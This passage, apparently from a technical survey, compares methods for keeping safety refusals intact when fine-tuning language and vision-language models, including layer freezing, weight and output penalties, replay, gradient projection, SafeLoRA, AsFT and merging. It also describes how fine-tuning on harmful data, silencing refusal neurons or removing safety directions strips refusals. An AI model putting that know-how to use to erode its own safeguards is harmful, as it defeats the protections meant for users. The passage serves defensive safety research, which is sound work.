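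The size of the benefit is a little uncertain because the "None" row doesn't match the 54.4% text ASR that Lee and colleagues report elsewhere for this VLM. The row's three safety figures are also almost identical to those of their Vicuna-based model. If the 54.4% figure is right, freezing prevented 30% of the rise rather than 36%. On the Vicuna-based model, SPPFT lowered text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6% and image ASR from 97.3% to 93.7%, and visual skill fell by about a point.

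One likely reason for the partial protection is that freezing fixes a layer's weights but not its input. Layers 0 to 5 continued to train, so the frozen layers received different inputs than they had when the model learned to refuse. The layers above the frozen ones could also change how they responded to their output.

The gain on images was probably small because Llama 2 Chat had never received an image, so its frozen layers held no image-specific refusals to preserve. The result doesn't show that freezing would fail on a finished VLM that already refuses harmful requests with images. The six-task experiment by Wang, Che and colleagues is closer to that situation and includes SPPFT as a baseline. A customer with a different backbone would also have to repeat the layer search, because the range of layers 6 to 14 is specific to Llama 2.

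### Penalizing movement of the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight move but makes some movements more expensive than others. It minimizes

task loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, Fᵢ is its importance for refusals and λ sets the overall strength. To estimate Fᵢ, the trainer runs safety examples through the starting model and averages the squared slope of the log-probability of the safe answer with respect to that weight. A steep slope means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the refusal.

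Suppose the loss on the customer's task has a constant slope of size 1 for each of two weights, and λ is 1. Each weight stops moving where the slope of the penalty, Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰), balances the slope of the task loss. A weight with importance Fᵢ = 100 therefore moves by 0.01, and a weight with importance 1 moves by 1.

This formula treats each weight separately. Refusals may depend on many weights together, so a large number of lightly penalized changes could still damage them. The importance scores also describe the starting model, so they become less accurate as training goes on.

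Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC on text-only models and found that it constrained the model too little on one task and too much on another. They safety-aligned Llama 2 7B with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on a harmless task. On school mathematics, ASR was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and still 44.8% with EWC. On Python programming, EWC cut ASR from 46.4% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of problems the model solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. Other weight penalties restrict only weight changes that depart from a direction associated with safety alignment.

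### Penalizing changes in the output

A penalty can also apply to what the model outputs, whatever happens to its weights. The usual choice is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in the answer, the trainer compares the probability p₀(v) that the starting model gives to each possible next token v with the probability p(v) from the model in training:

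KL = Σ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The trainer averages it over all positions, multiplies it by a strength λ and adds it to the task loss. This requires running a copy of the starting model during training.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, argue that a uniform penalty of this kind fails in one of two ways when the training data includes harmful examples. If it is weak, the model loses its refusals, and if it is strong, the model can't learn the task. An invented example with only four possible tokens shows why. These are the probabilities for the first word of an answer about an invoice:

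| Token | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 8% | 8% | 0.8% |
| "cannot" | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| "Total" | 30% | 80% | 33% |
| "Amount" | 60% | 10% | 66% |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Model A has learned the customer's preferred wording and kept both refusal words. Model B has learned almost nothing about the task and has lost nine tenths of its refusal probability. Yet the KL penalty is more than five times as large for A, so any penalty weight low enough to let A learn would barely restrain B.

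Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, applies the penalty only to about 50 "safety tokens". To find them, the trainer has a safety-aligned model answer harmful questions, then computes next-token probabilities at each position for both that model and its pre-alignment version. The safety tokens are those whose average probability under the aligned model is highest relative to the unaligned version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I" and "cannot", but also "or", "can" and the comma.

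The evidence that these tokens control refusal is mixed. When Wang and colleagues raised the scores of all 50 tokens in the unaligned Qwen2.5-7B, its ASR fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. They tested only harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests the altered model would refuse. Blocking the same tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them.

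Let w(v) be the average probability gap for a safety token v. PACT weights the starting model's probabilities by these gaps and rescales them to sum to 1:

q₀(v) = p₀(v)w(v) / Σ p₀(u)w(u)

where the sum covers all safety tokens u. The penalty is then Σ q₀(v) · log(q₀(v) / q(v)), where q(v) comes from the model in training, restricted to the same tokens but without the weights.

In the invoice example, PACT lets Model A swap "Amount" for "Total" without adding to the penalty, because neither is a safety token. Its effect on Model B depends on whether q uses raw or rescaled probabilities, which the paper leaves unclear. If q uses the raw probabilities, B's penalty exceeds A's by log 10, or 2.30. If the trainer rescales q to sum to 1, as the paper's word "distribution" suggests, B's penalty equals A's, because "I" and "cannot" became less likely by the same factor. A rescaled penalty would still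 discourage a shift from "cannot" to "can", since both are safety tokens. Anyone implementing PACT should therefore also track the total probability of the safety tokens.

PACT's other main component deals with harmful training examples. When the starting model reads a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, its own tendency to refuse weakens, so it becomes a poor reference. PACT therefore blends in the scores that the starting model gives when it sees only the answer so far:

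reference scores = (1 − c) · scores with the request + c · scores without it

c depends on how widely each model spreads its probability across the safety tokens. The formula keeps c between about 0.27 and 0.73 in the first part of the answer. The request-free share shrinks later.

Wang and colleagues added these components one at a time while tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones. The results are percentages:

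| Training | News accuracy | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.9 | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 89.3 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| Penalty on safety tokens only | 88.5 | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| Weights added | 89.2 | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| Request-free reference added | 88.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Fading added (full PACT) | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped, but the request-free reference helped most. It is unclear how well a uniform penalty would do with that reference. News accuracy hardly varied, so this task doesn't show what happens when a penalty is too strong.

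That problem is clearer in the mathematics results. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%. With Constrained SFT, an earlier method that also limits departures from the starting model, accuracy was 56.0% and the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) was still 80%. PACT reached 80.9% accuracy with an ASR of 29.5%.

The case for PACT is weaker on harmless data. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left the HarmBench ASR at 8%, close to the starting model's 7%. PACT lowered the ASR to 6% but reduced news accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

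All of these experiments used text-only models. To adapt PACT to a VLM, the trainer would need a version of the backbone from before safety alignment, which the developer may not have released. The trainer would also have to decide whether the request-free reference should see the image.

### Replaying stored outputs

The KL penalty and PACT compare the two models on the customer's own examples, few of which would normally prompt a refusal. Dark experience replay (DER) makes the comparison on stored safety examples instead:

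1. Before fine-tuning, run the starting model on a set of harmful requests with their refusals. Save its raw score for every possible token at each position in the refusal.
2. During fine-tuning, draw examples from this store and add λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖² to the task loss, where z₀(x) is the saved scores for example x and z(x) is the current ones.

This resembles mixing safety data into the training set, but the model learns to reproduce the starting model's scores for every possible next token, not just the words of one refusal.

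Alssum and colleagues compared DER with several other continual learning methods, which aim to teach models new tasks without making them forget old ones. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last internal vectors on the customer's data close to those of the starting model. A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each training step that would increase the loss on them. Each cell in this table gives ASR and then task score, both in percent, after tuning Llama 2 7B on harmless data.

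| Method | Mathematics | Movie-review sentiment | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

Alssum and colleagues rank DER best overall, but in these figures A-GEM was almost as safe and scored slightly higher on all three tasks. The mathematics test had only 500 questions, so a gap of two or three points there could be due to chance.

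DER's advantage appeared when 10% of the training data was harmful. Its ASR ranged from 1.7% to 5.9% across the tasks, compared with 6.8% to 16.6% for A-GEM. With 30% harmful data in the mathematics set, DER's ASR was 4.8%, while LwF's had risen to 59.9%. LwF appears to have performed well with 10% harmful data, but five of its six main figures for that setting are identical to those for harmless data, which may be a reporting error.

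Most of DER's benefit seems to come from the safety examples themselves. SafeInstr, which only mixes safety data into the training set, had ASRs of 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% with 10% harmful data, against 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER. Reducing the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR on the mathematics run only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

The DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues don't report this rate for the aligned model before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether DER added over-refusal or preserved the model's existing over-refusal.

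The comparison covered three text-only models, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. A VLM version of DER should store harmful requests that include images as well as text-only ones, because text-only safety data left LLaVA-1.5 almost as vulnerable to FigStep as before.

Storage can also become a problem. For 250 refusals of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 150,000, the saved scores take about 7.5 gigabytes at two bytes per score. The trainer can avoid this by keeping the starting model loaded and computing its scores during training.

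### Where refusals sit in newer VLMs

Freezing a few layers makes most sense if refusals depend mainly on those layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the individual neurons behind refusals in the backbones of ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their procedure was:

1. Find neurons whose activity differs between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers.
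2. Replace each neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests, and keep the neuron if the model becomes significantly less likely to begin with a refusal.
3. Hold those neurons at their harmless averages and search again, for up to three rounds, because backup neurons can take over.

For written requests, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of the total. In the five models whose layers they plotted, most of these neurons were in the middle of the backbone. Silencing them lowered refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 85% to 13%, while Qwen3.5-9B's fell only from 98% to 90%. In some models, silencing the neurons mainly changed how refusals were worded rather than whether the model refused.

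The location of these neurons fits SPPFT's choice of middle layers, which makes freezing those layers a reasonable way to protect text refusals. But Li and colleagues silenced neurons in already trained models, so their result isn't direct evidence that freezing works. A neuron that is necessary for refusal can still stop responding properly if fine-tuning changes the layers that feed into it.

To study image refusals, Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The same search found between 0 and 9 neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. Silencing the text neurons, however, lowered refusals of harmful images by about 20 points on average. Protecting the text neurons would therefore probably preserve some image refusals, but the search found no similarly small set of neurons responsible for the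 rest.

Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the models' internal vectors. They conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety while visual safety needs at least 50, but their results for Qwen2.5-VL support a weaker contrast. Removing 5 visual directions cut refusals by 33 points and removing 50 cut them by 53, but removing random directions also cut refusals, and by more at 50 than at 5. After subtracting the effect of random removal, the visual effect grew only from 22 to 28 points.

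*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that recognizing harm and refusing it are separate in aligned VLMs, so finding where a model detects harm does not show where it produces the refusal. A search for layers to freeze should therefore measure changes in refusals, as SPPFT's scaling step does. For a VLM, the search should test harmful images as well as text, because a band of layers chosen using text alone may miss much of what the model uses to refuse harmful images.

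## Removing the part of an update that damages safety

Freezing weights or penalizing changes to them limits the damage to safety, but it also limits how well the model can learn the customer's task. Projection is more selective. It splits a change in the weights into two parts and removes the one thought to weaken refusals. Some methods do this to the gradient at every training step, and others to the finished update. Each needs a direction in weight space that represents safety, or a small set of such directions called a safety subspace. The methods differ in how they find it and in which part they remove.

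### A conflict between two gradients

Suppose a model has only two weights. On the current batch, the gradient of the customer's task loss is g_task = (1, −3). The gradient of a safety loss, computed on harmful requests paired with refusals, is g_safe = (1, 1). A gradient points toward higher loss, so training on the task moves the weights the opposite way, by −η · g_task for a small step size η.

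The dot product reveals whether that step will hurt safety:

g_task · g_safe = (1)(1) + (−3)(1) = −2

A negative result means conflict. The step lowers the task loss by about 10η but raises the safety loss by about 2η. To remove the conflict, the trainer subtracts the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient:

g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2)

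The dot product of g′ and g_safe is zero, so a small step along −g′ leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. It still lowers the task loss by about 8η, or 80% of the reduction from the original step. In general, this fraction is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the original task gradient and g_safe.

The guarantee holds only for small steps and plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately, so their steps are usually not quite perpendicular to the safety gradient.

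### Projecting the gradient during training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply this subtraction throughout fine-tuning. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute g_task on a batch of the customer's data and g_safe on a batch of safety examples.
2. If their dot product is negative, replace g_task with g′. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Move the weights against g′ + ρ · g_safe, where ρ sets the emphasis on safety and is 1 by default.

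The safety loss is the KL divergence between the starting model's outputs and the current model's outputs on the safety examples.

Yi and colleagues tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples of movie-review sentiment, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Averaged across these proportions, the rate of harmful answers was 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad, while task accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. On school mathematics, the harmful rate fell from 33.2% to 3.8% and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.2%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar safety results. The method used 100 safety examples, and 20 worked as well. It used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The tests didn't measure over-refusal.

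It is hard to tell how much of SafeGrad's benefit comes from projection, because the ablations vary the loss, the number of safety examples and ρ, but don't include a run with the KL loss and no projection. With 20% harmful data, mixing safety examples into the training set left a harmful rate of 32.7%. The rate was 11.7% for SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on refusals and 4.4% with the KL loss. But SafeGrad also trains on a safety batch at every step, which is much more safety training than mixing 100 examples into 1,000.

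The measured conflicts were also small. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with 100%, so projection would remove less than 3% of the task gradient's squared length. A small cosine can still matter if the task gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. With a cosine of −0.05 and ρ = 1, the conflict outweighs the added safety gradient only if the task gradient is more than 20 times as long.

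On harmless data the cosine was 0.02, so there was no conflict on average. For a customer with clean data, SafeGrad's projection may therefore change the update very little, and the added safety gradient would provide most of the protection. The KL loss also has zero gradient at the start of training, because the two models are identical, so no conflict can appear until the model has already drifted.

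Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report more conflict. They find that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while task gradients spread over many more. The two subspaces are often negatively correlated. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. If u₁ to u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, each oriented to agree with the average safety gradient, one way to write this is

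g′ = g_task − Σ (g_task · uᵢ) uᵢ, summed only over directions where g_task · uᵢ < 0

When the subspace has only one direction, this is the same subtraction as SafeGrad's. A subspace with more directions can protect several kinds of refusal at once, whereas a single averaged safety gradient can hide a conflict with some of them.

Zhang and colleagues say that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports this for LLMs, finding that the gradient from one general refusal closely matches that from a whole batch. The SPF abstract reports that the method maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety alignment, even after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. It gives no figures for either claim and describes the method only for LLMs.

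### Projecting the finished update

SafeLoRA needs no safety examples and no extra training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two versions of the same model, an aligned one such as Llama 2 Chat and an unaligned one such as the Llama 2 base model. For each layer that LoRA has tuned, the procedure is:

1. Compute the alignment matrix V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a projection matrix C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, or the faster substitute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
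3. Compute the cosine similarity between the LoRA update ΔW and its projection CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

Raising the threshold τ projects more layers, which makes the model safer but reduces task performance. For Llama 2 on dialogue summaries, τ = 0.35 selected seven layers, about 11% of those tuned. Llama 3 required projecting about 35% of its tuned layers.

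These are the results for dialogue summaries. The task score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and string matching determines the ASR. The "mixed" runs add 100 harmful examples to 1,000 harmless ones.

| Model and data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, SafeLoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, harmless | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, mixed | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 | 49.8 |
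| Llama 3 8B, harmless | 7.3% | 7.0% | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4 | 49.0 |

On harmless data, SafeLoRA helped Llama 2 but did almost nothing for Llama 3, which had lost little safety. After training on Alpaca, a larger set of harmless instructions, Llama 2's attack success rate was 86.7% with LoRA and 6.7% with SafeLoRA. The 86.7% probably overstates the danger, because GPT-4 gave the same answers an average harmfulness score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

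Independent results are less consistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 8B on mathematics, SafeLoRA raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.6% and lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 5.9%. On science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 75.9% and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 9.7%. The two Llama models they tested lost accuracy on most tasks.

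The formulas should be checked before they are applied to a new model. If V is a square matrix of full rank, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the identity matrix, and the exact projection leaves every update unchanged. Many attention matrices are square, and ordinary training usually changes them in every direction, which gives V full rank. Hsu and colleagues saw a large effect from the exact version, so either V was not of full rank or numerical error in the inversion altered the result.

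The faster substitute has a different problem. It isn't a true projection, because doubling V doubles C. If V is small, CΔW can be close to zero, and SafeLoRA then mostly deletes the update in the selected layers. One experiment fits this reading. After tuning Llama 2 on 100 purely harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues projected every tuned layer. The resulting model had an ASR of 3.03% and scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the original model. Losing everything the model learned in tuning is ideal when all the data is harmful, but a customer who tuned it for a real task would also lose what it learned about that task.

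A customer can check for this by computing ‖CΔW‖/‖ΔW‖ for each projected layer. If the ratio is close to zero, a fair baseline is the same model with those layers reset to their starting weights.

### Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights but apply it during training. They argue that SafeLoRA's all-or-nothing choice for each layer disrupts features that span several layers. AsFT instead minimizes

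task loss + λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where I is the identity matrix and C is the exact projection from SafeLoRA. The update can move freely within the alignment subspace, and the penalty grows as it moves outside.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with 1,000 training examples, using five data mixtures that ranged from clean to 20% harmful. Averaged across the mixtures, the rate of harmful answers was 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% with SafeLoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Task accuracy averaged 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8%, respectively. Nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers came from the mixtures with harmful data. On clean data, the rate was only 2.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.6% with AsFT. They also tested Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and all the tests used text only.

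AsFT seems to do less well on mathematics. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) used it as a baseline on Llama 2 and found an average of 14.4% harmful answers and 26.0% accuracy. GuardSpace, the paper's own method, had 3.6% harmful answers and 28.0% accuracy.

The exact formula causes the same problem in AsFT. If V is square and has full rank, I − C is zero and the penalty disappears. A trainer can avoid this by building C from only the largest few directions of V. *LoX* (2025), a method for making alignment more robust before release, defines its safety subspace this way.

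### Which direction is the safe one

| Method | Where the safe direction comes from | What the method removes or penalizes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Gradient on safety examples, recomputed at each step | Task movement that raises the safety loss | Safety examples and a copy of the starting model |
| SPF | Low-rank subspace of safety gradients | Task movement that conflicts with the subspace | As little as one safety example |
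| SafeLoRA | Aligned minus unaligned weights | Movement outside the subspace, in selected layers | Both sets of weights |
| AsFT | Aligned minus unaligned weights | Movement outside the subspace, in every tuned layer | Both sets of weights |

These assumptions can lead to opposite choices about which part of an update to keep. In the two-weight example, the customer's data moves the weights by a multiple of (−1, 3), which is the sum of (1, 1), which directly raises the safety loss, and (−2, 2), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. SafeGrad removes (1, 1) and keeps (−2, 2). If the alignment direction lay on the same line as the safety gradient, SafeLoRA's projection would keep (1, 1) and remove (−2, 2), and AsFT would penalize only (−2, 2).

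The SafeLoRA projection and the AsFT penalty don't distinguish between moving forward and backward along the alignment direction, because both movements stay in the same subspace. In the extreme case, fine-tuning produces ΔW = −V, where V is the aligned weights minus the unaligned weights. This returns the layer to its unaligned weights, yet the exact SafeLoRA projection leaves the update unchanged and the AsFT penalty is zero. A low-rank LoRA update can't reproduce all of −V, but it can reproduce the largest parts.

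The evidence is mixed on whether real fine-tuning moves that way. *LoX* proposes that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the largest directions of the alignment update, which would put the damage inside the subspace. Yang and colleagues found that updates from harmful data had a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. They conclude that harmful movement is mostly perpendicular to alignment.

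That second result is weak support for AsFT. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so an update from harmless data is probably nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction too. If the alignment subspace is small, AsFT's penalty covers almost the whole update and works much like an ordinary penalty on the update's size. A run with the plain penalty λ‖ΔW‖² would show whether using the alignment direction helps.

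Two other methods do the opposite and keep the update out of the safety subspace. *SaLoRA* (2025) defines the safety region as the weights that respond most to harmful prompts. GuardSpace finds a similar region, starts LoRA from the components that matter least to it, and restricts training so that each layer's outputs on harmful prompts barely change. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on harmless data with SaLoRA raised the refusal rate from 82% to 99%, but ordinary LoRA also raised it, to 95%. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA's ASR was still 84%.

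All of these methods assume that the task doesn't need the directions that safety occupies. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found that subspaces which strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior, and that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. If they are right, projection can still help with tasks that don't need the shared directions, but no subspace will separate safety from skill in general. The small task losses above don't rule this out, since sentiment analysis and summarization are easy for these models and probably require little new learning.

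### What changes in a vision-language model

There appears to be no published test of SafeLoRA, SafeGrad, SPF or AsFT on a VLM fine-tuned with images. Yi and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, which can take images, but tuned and tested it only on text. HPA, Wang and colleagues' VLM method, includes an orthogonal step, but it removes movement parallel to the previous weights rather than to a safety direction. *OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses projection earlier, while the developer is aligning the model, and also tests only LLMs.

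The closest evidence comes from editing a VLM's internal vectors while it answers, without changing any weights. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) estimated one subspace from image vectors and another from text vectors, then removed the directions most associated with successful attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, attack success rates on two image-text benchmarks fell from 25–40% to below 10%, and general visual scores dropped by 2–8%. This makes it plausible that useful safety directions exist in VLMs, but it doesn't show that protecting them during fine-tuning would preserve refusals.

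SafeLoRA and AsFT need an unaligned version of the model to compare with the aligned one, but parts of a VLM may not have one. The vision encoder usually never went through safety alignment, and the projector did not exist before visual training. The backbone may have a public base version, but the difference between the base LLM and its chat version reflects alignment on text, along with everything else the developer taught the chat model. Visual training has also since moved the backbone away from both versions. The right comparison would be the same VLM just before its own safety alignment, but developers rarely release that version.

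A trainer could instead create the unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on a few harmful samples. Hsu and colleagues did this with an LLM and got almost the same safety scores as with the official base model. Doing it with harmful image-text examples would give an alignment matrix for the projector as well as the backbone. Nobody seems to have tried this on a VLM, and the trainer would have to keep the unsafe model secure.

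SafeGrad and SPF don't need a twin, but they depend on the safety examples they are given. Text examples may not cover refusals that depend on an image, just as text-only safety data did little to protect LLaVA-1.5 against FigStep. One text refusal may therefore capture the main safety direction in an LLM but leave out much of what keeps a VLM safe.

Images also make it harder to protect every output, which is GuardSpace's goal. If each picture becomes 256 vectors, 200 harmful pictures give 51,200 vectors. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, these could easily span the input space. No nonzero update would then keep the outputs for all of them exactly unchanged. The trainer would have to accept approximate protection and choose which directions to protect, and some of those will also carry ordinary visual content. A customer teaching a VLM to read a new kind of scan may need to change how the layer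 responds to those directions.

### Estimating and checking a subspace with images

The procedure below adapts the gradient methods to a VLM. The whole procedure is untested, though some steps have precedents.

1. Give the starting VLM harmful requests and save its refusals. Include text alone, harmless images with harmful text, harmful images, and requests written inside an image. Wang and colleagues collected image-text refusals this way for HPA. Leave out any request that the model answers.
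2. For each refusal, compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to the weights that fine-tuning will change. The KL loss won't work at this point, since its gradient is zero. LoRA usually starts with its B matrix at zero, which makes the initial gradient for A zero as well, so the trainer should use the gradient for B or for the full weight matrix. This step is untested on VLMs.
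3. Find the main directions among the text gradients and among the image gradients separately, using singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the gradients they account for. Keep the top few from each group and combine them into one set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U. The low-rank pattern has support in LLMs, but separate groups for text and images are untested in fine-tuning.
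4. Fine-tune with the conflicting components removed, and re-estimate U from time to time, because the gradients change as the model does. This is also untested on VLMs.

Before training, the trainer can measure how much of any gradient g lies in the subspace:

coverage = ‖Uᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

Suppose a subspace built from text refusals covers 85% of the gradient for new text refusals but only 30% for new image refusals. The subspace then misses most of what the image refusals depend on. If it also covers 12% of the customer's task gradient, removing the entire subspace from the update would reduce task progress in a small step by about 12%. These figures are invented, but measuring each one takes only a few hundred gradients.

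The subspace should also be tested on harmless requests in the same formats as the attacks. Fu and colleagues contrasted attack images, including FigStep's images of written lists, with ordinary photos. A direction found from such a contrast could partly represent the presence of writing in an image. If the subspace covers the gradients for harmless written lists as well as those for refusals, it probably isn't specific to safety.

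Coverage only describes gradients, so the next check tests behavior by moving the starting weights a short distance along the subspace, in the direction that raises the safety loss. The model should then refuse fewer new harmful image requests while still answering harmless ones coherently. Moving the weights the same distance in random directions should have much less effect.

The final check is to fine-tune the VLM on the customer's data four times: without a defense, with a text-only subspace, with the combined subspace, and with a random subspace of the same size. The last three runs should use the same safety loss and weight. If the random subspace preserves refusals as well as the combined one, the projection has not protected anything specific to safety.

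## Merging the fine-tuned model with a safer one

Merging combines the weights of two trained models, usually by a weighted average. It needs no further training and can run on a CPU. Averaging the fine-tuned model with its starting model only undoes part of the fine-tuning, while averaging it with a separately trained safety model can add refusals that the starting model never had.

### Averaging with the starting model

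Let θ_start be the weights before fine-tuning and θ_tuned the weights after it. Linear merging with a ratio λ between 0 and 1 gives

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_start + λθ_tuned = θ_start + λ(θ_tuned − θ_start)

The second form shows that the merge only shrinks the update. With λ = 0.6, every weight keeps 60% of its change. For a LoRA update, this is the same as multiplying its scale by 0.6. Multiplying both B and A by 0.6 would instead shrink their product to 36% of its original size.

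Shrinking the fine-tuning update can help because behavior doesn't change in proportion to the weights. If applying 60% of the update keeps nearly all of the gain in task accuracy but does only half of the damage to refusals, the smaller update is better.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested merging on three aligned text models and four harmless tasks, with three training runs per combination. They chose the merging weight λ on validation data. The merged models often had an attack success rate (ASR) near that of the starting model and performed the tasks as well as the unmerged fine-tuned models or slightly better. Dropout and weight decay, two common regularization methods, helped much less. Merging also restored most of the ability to follow formatting instructions that Llama 3 8B had lost. The tests used direct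 harmful requests, so they don't cover jailbreaks.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) included this kind of merge as a baseline in eight runs, covering four text models and two tasks. In six runs, the merged model's rate of harmful answers was between those of the starting and tuned models, and in the other two it was slightly below the starting model's. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, for example, rose from 11.3% to 28.3% after mathematics training and fell to 13.5% after merging. The loss of skill varied. Qwen2.5 7B's mathematics accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.0% with training, then dropped to 65.7% after merging, so it lost half of its gain.

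The starting model must be aligned. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned text models with their base versions, which had no such tuning, and safety scores on a toxicity test fell as the base model's share grew. A customer who merges with the base version by mistake could therefore make the fine-tuned model less safe.

### Adding a separately trained safety model

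Suppose a trainer makes two copies of the same starting VLM and trains one on the customer's task and the other on safety data. Giving the safety copy, or donor, a share a of the average produces

θ_merged = aθ_safe + (1 − a)θ_task = θ_start + a · Δ_safe + (1 − a) · Δ_task

where each Δ is that copy's update. The task update shrinks as before, but the merge also adds part of an update that teaches refusals. A provider could train the donor once and reuse it for every customer who starts from the same VLM.

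The two models need the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart, and must come from the same original model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the same architecture isn't enough because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. If unit 1 detects edges and unit 2 detects colors in one network, and the reverse is true in another, averaging the networks gives two units that each respond half to edges and half to colors. Models fine-tuned from the same weights usually keep their units in the same order.

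They also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging. For an equal average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss of the merged model − average loss of the two ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage.

For VLMs, the projectors also need to come from the same original checkpoint. The models' vocabularies may differ if one developer added special tokens. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025), which merges text models into VLMs, uses one model's vector for a token when the other model lacks that token.

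### Merging a VLGuard-trained VLM with a chat-tuned one

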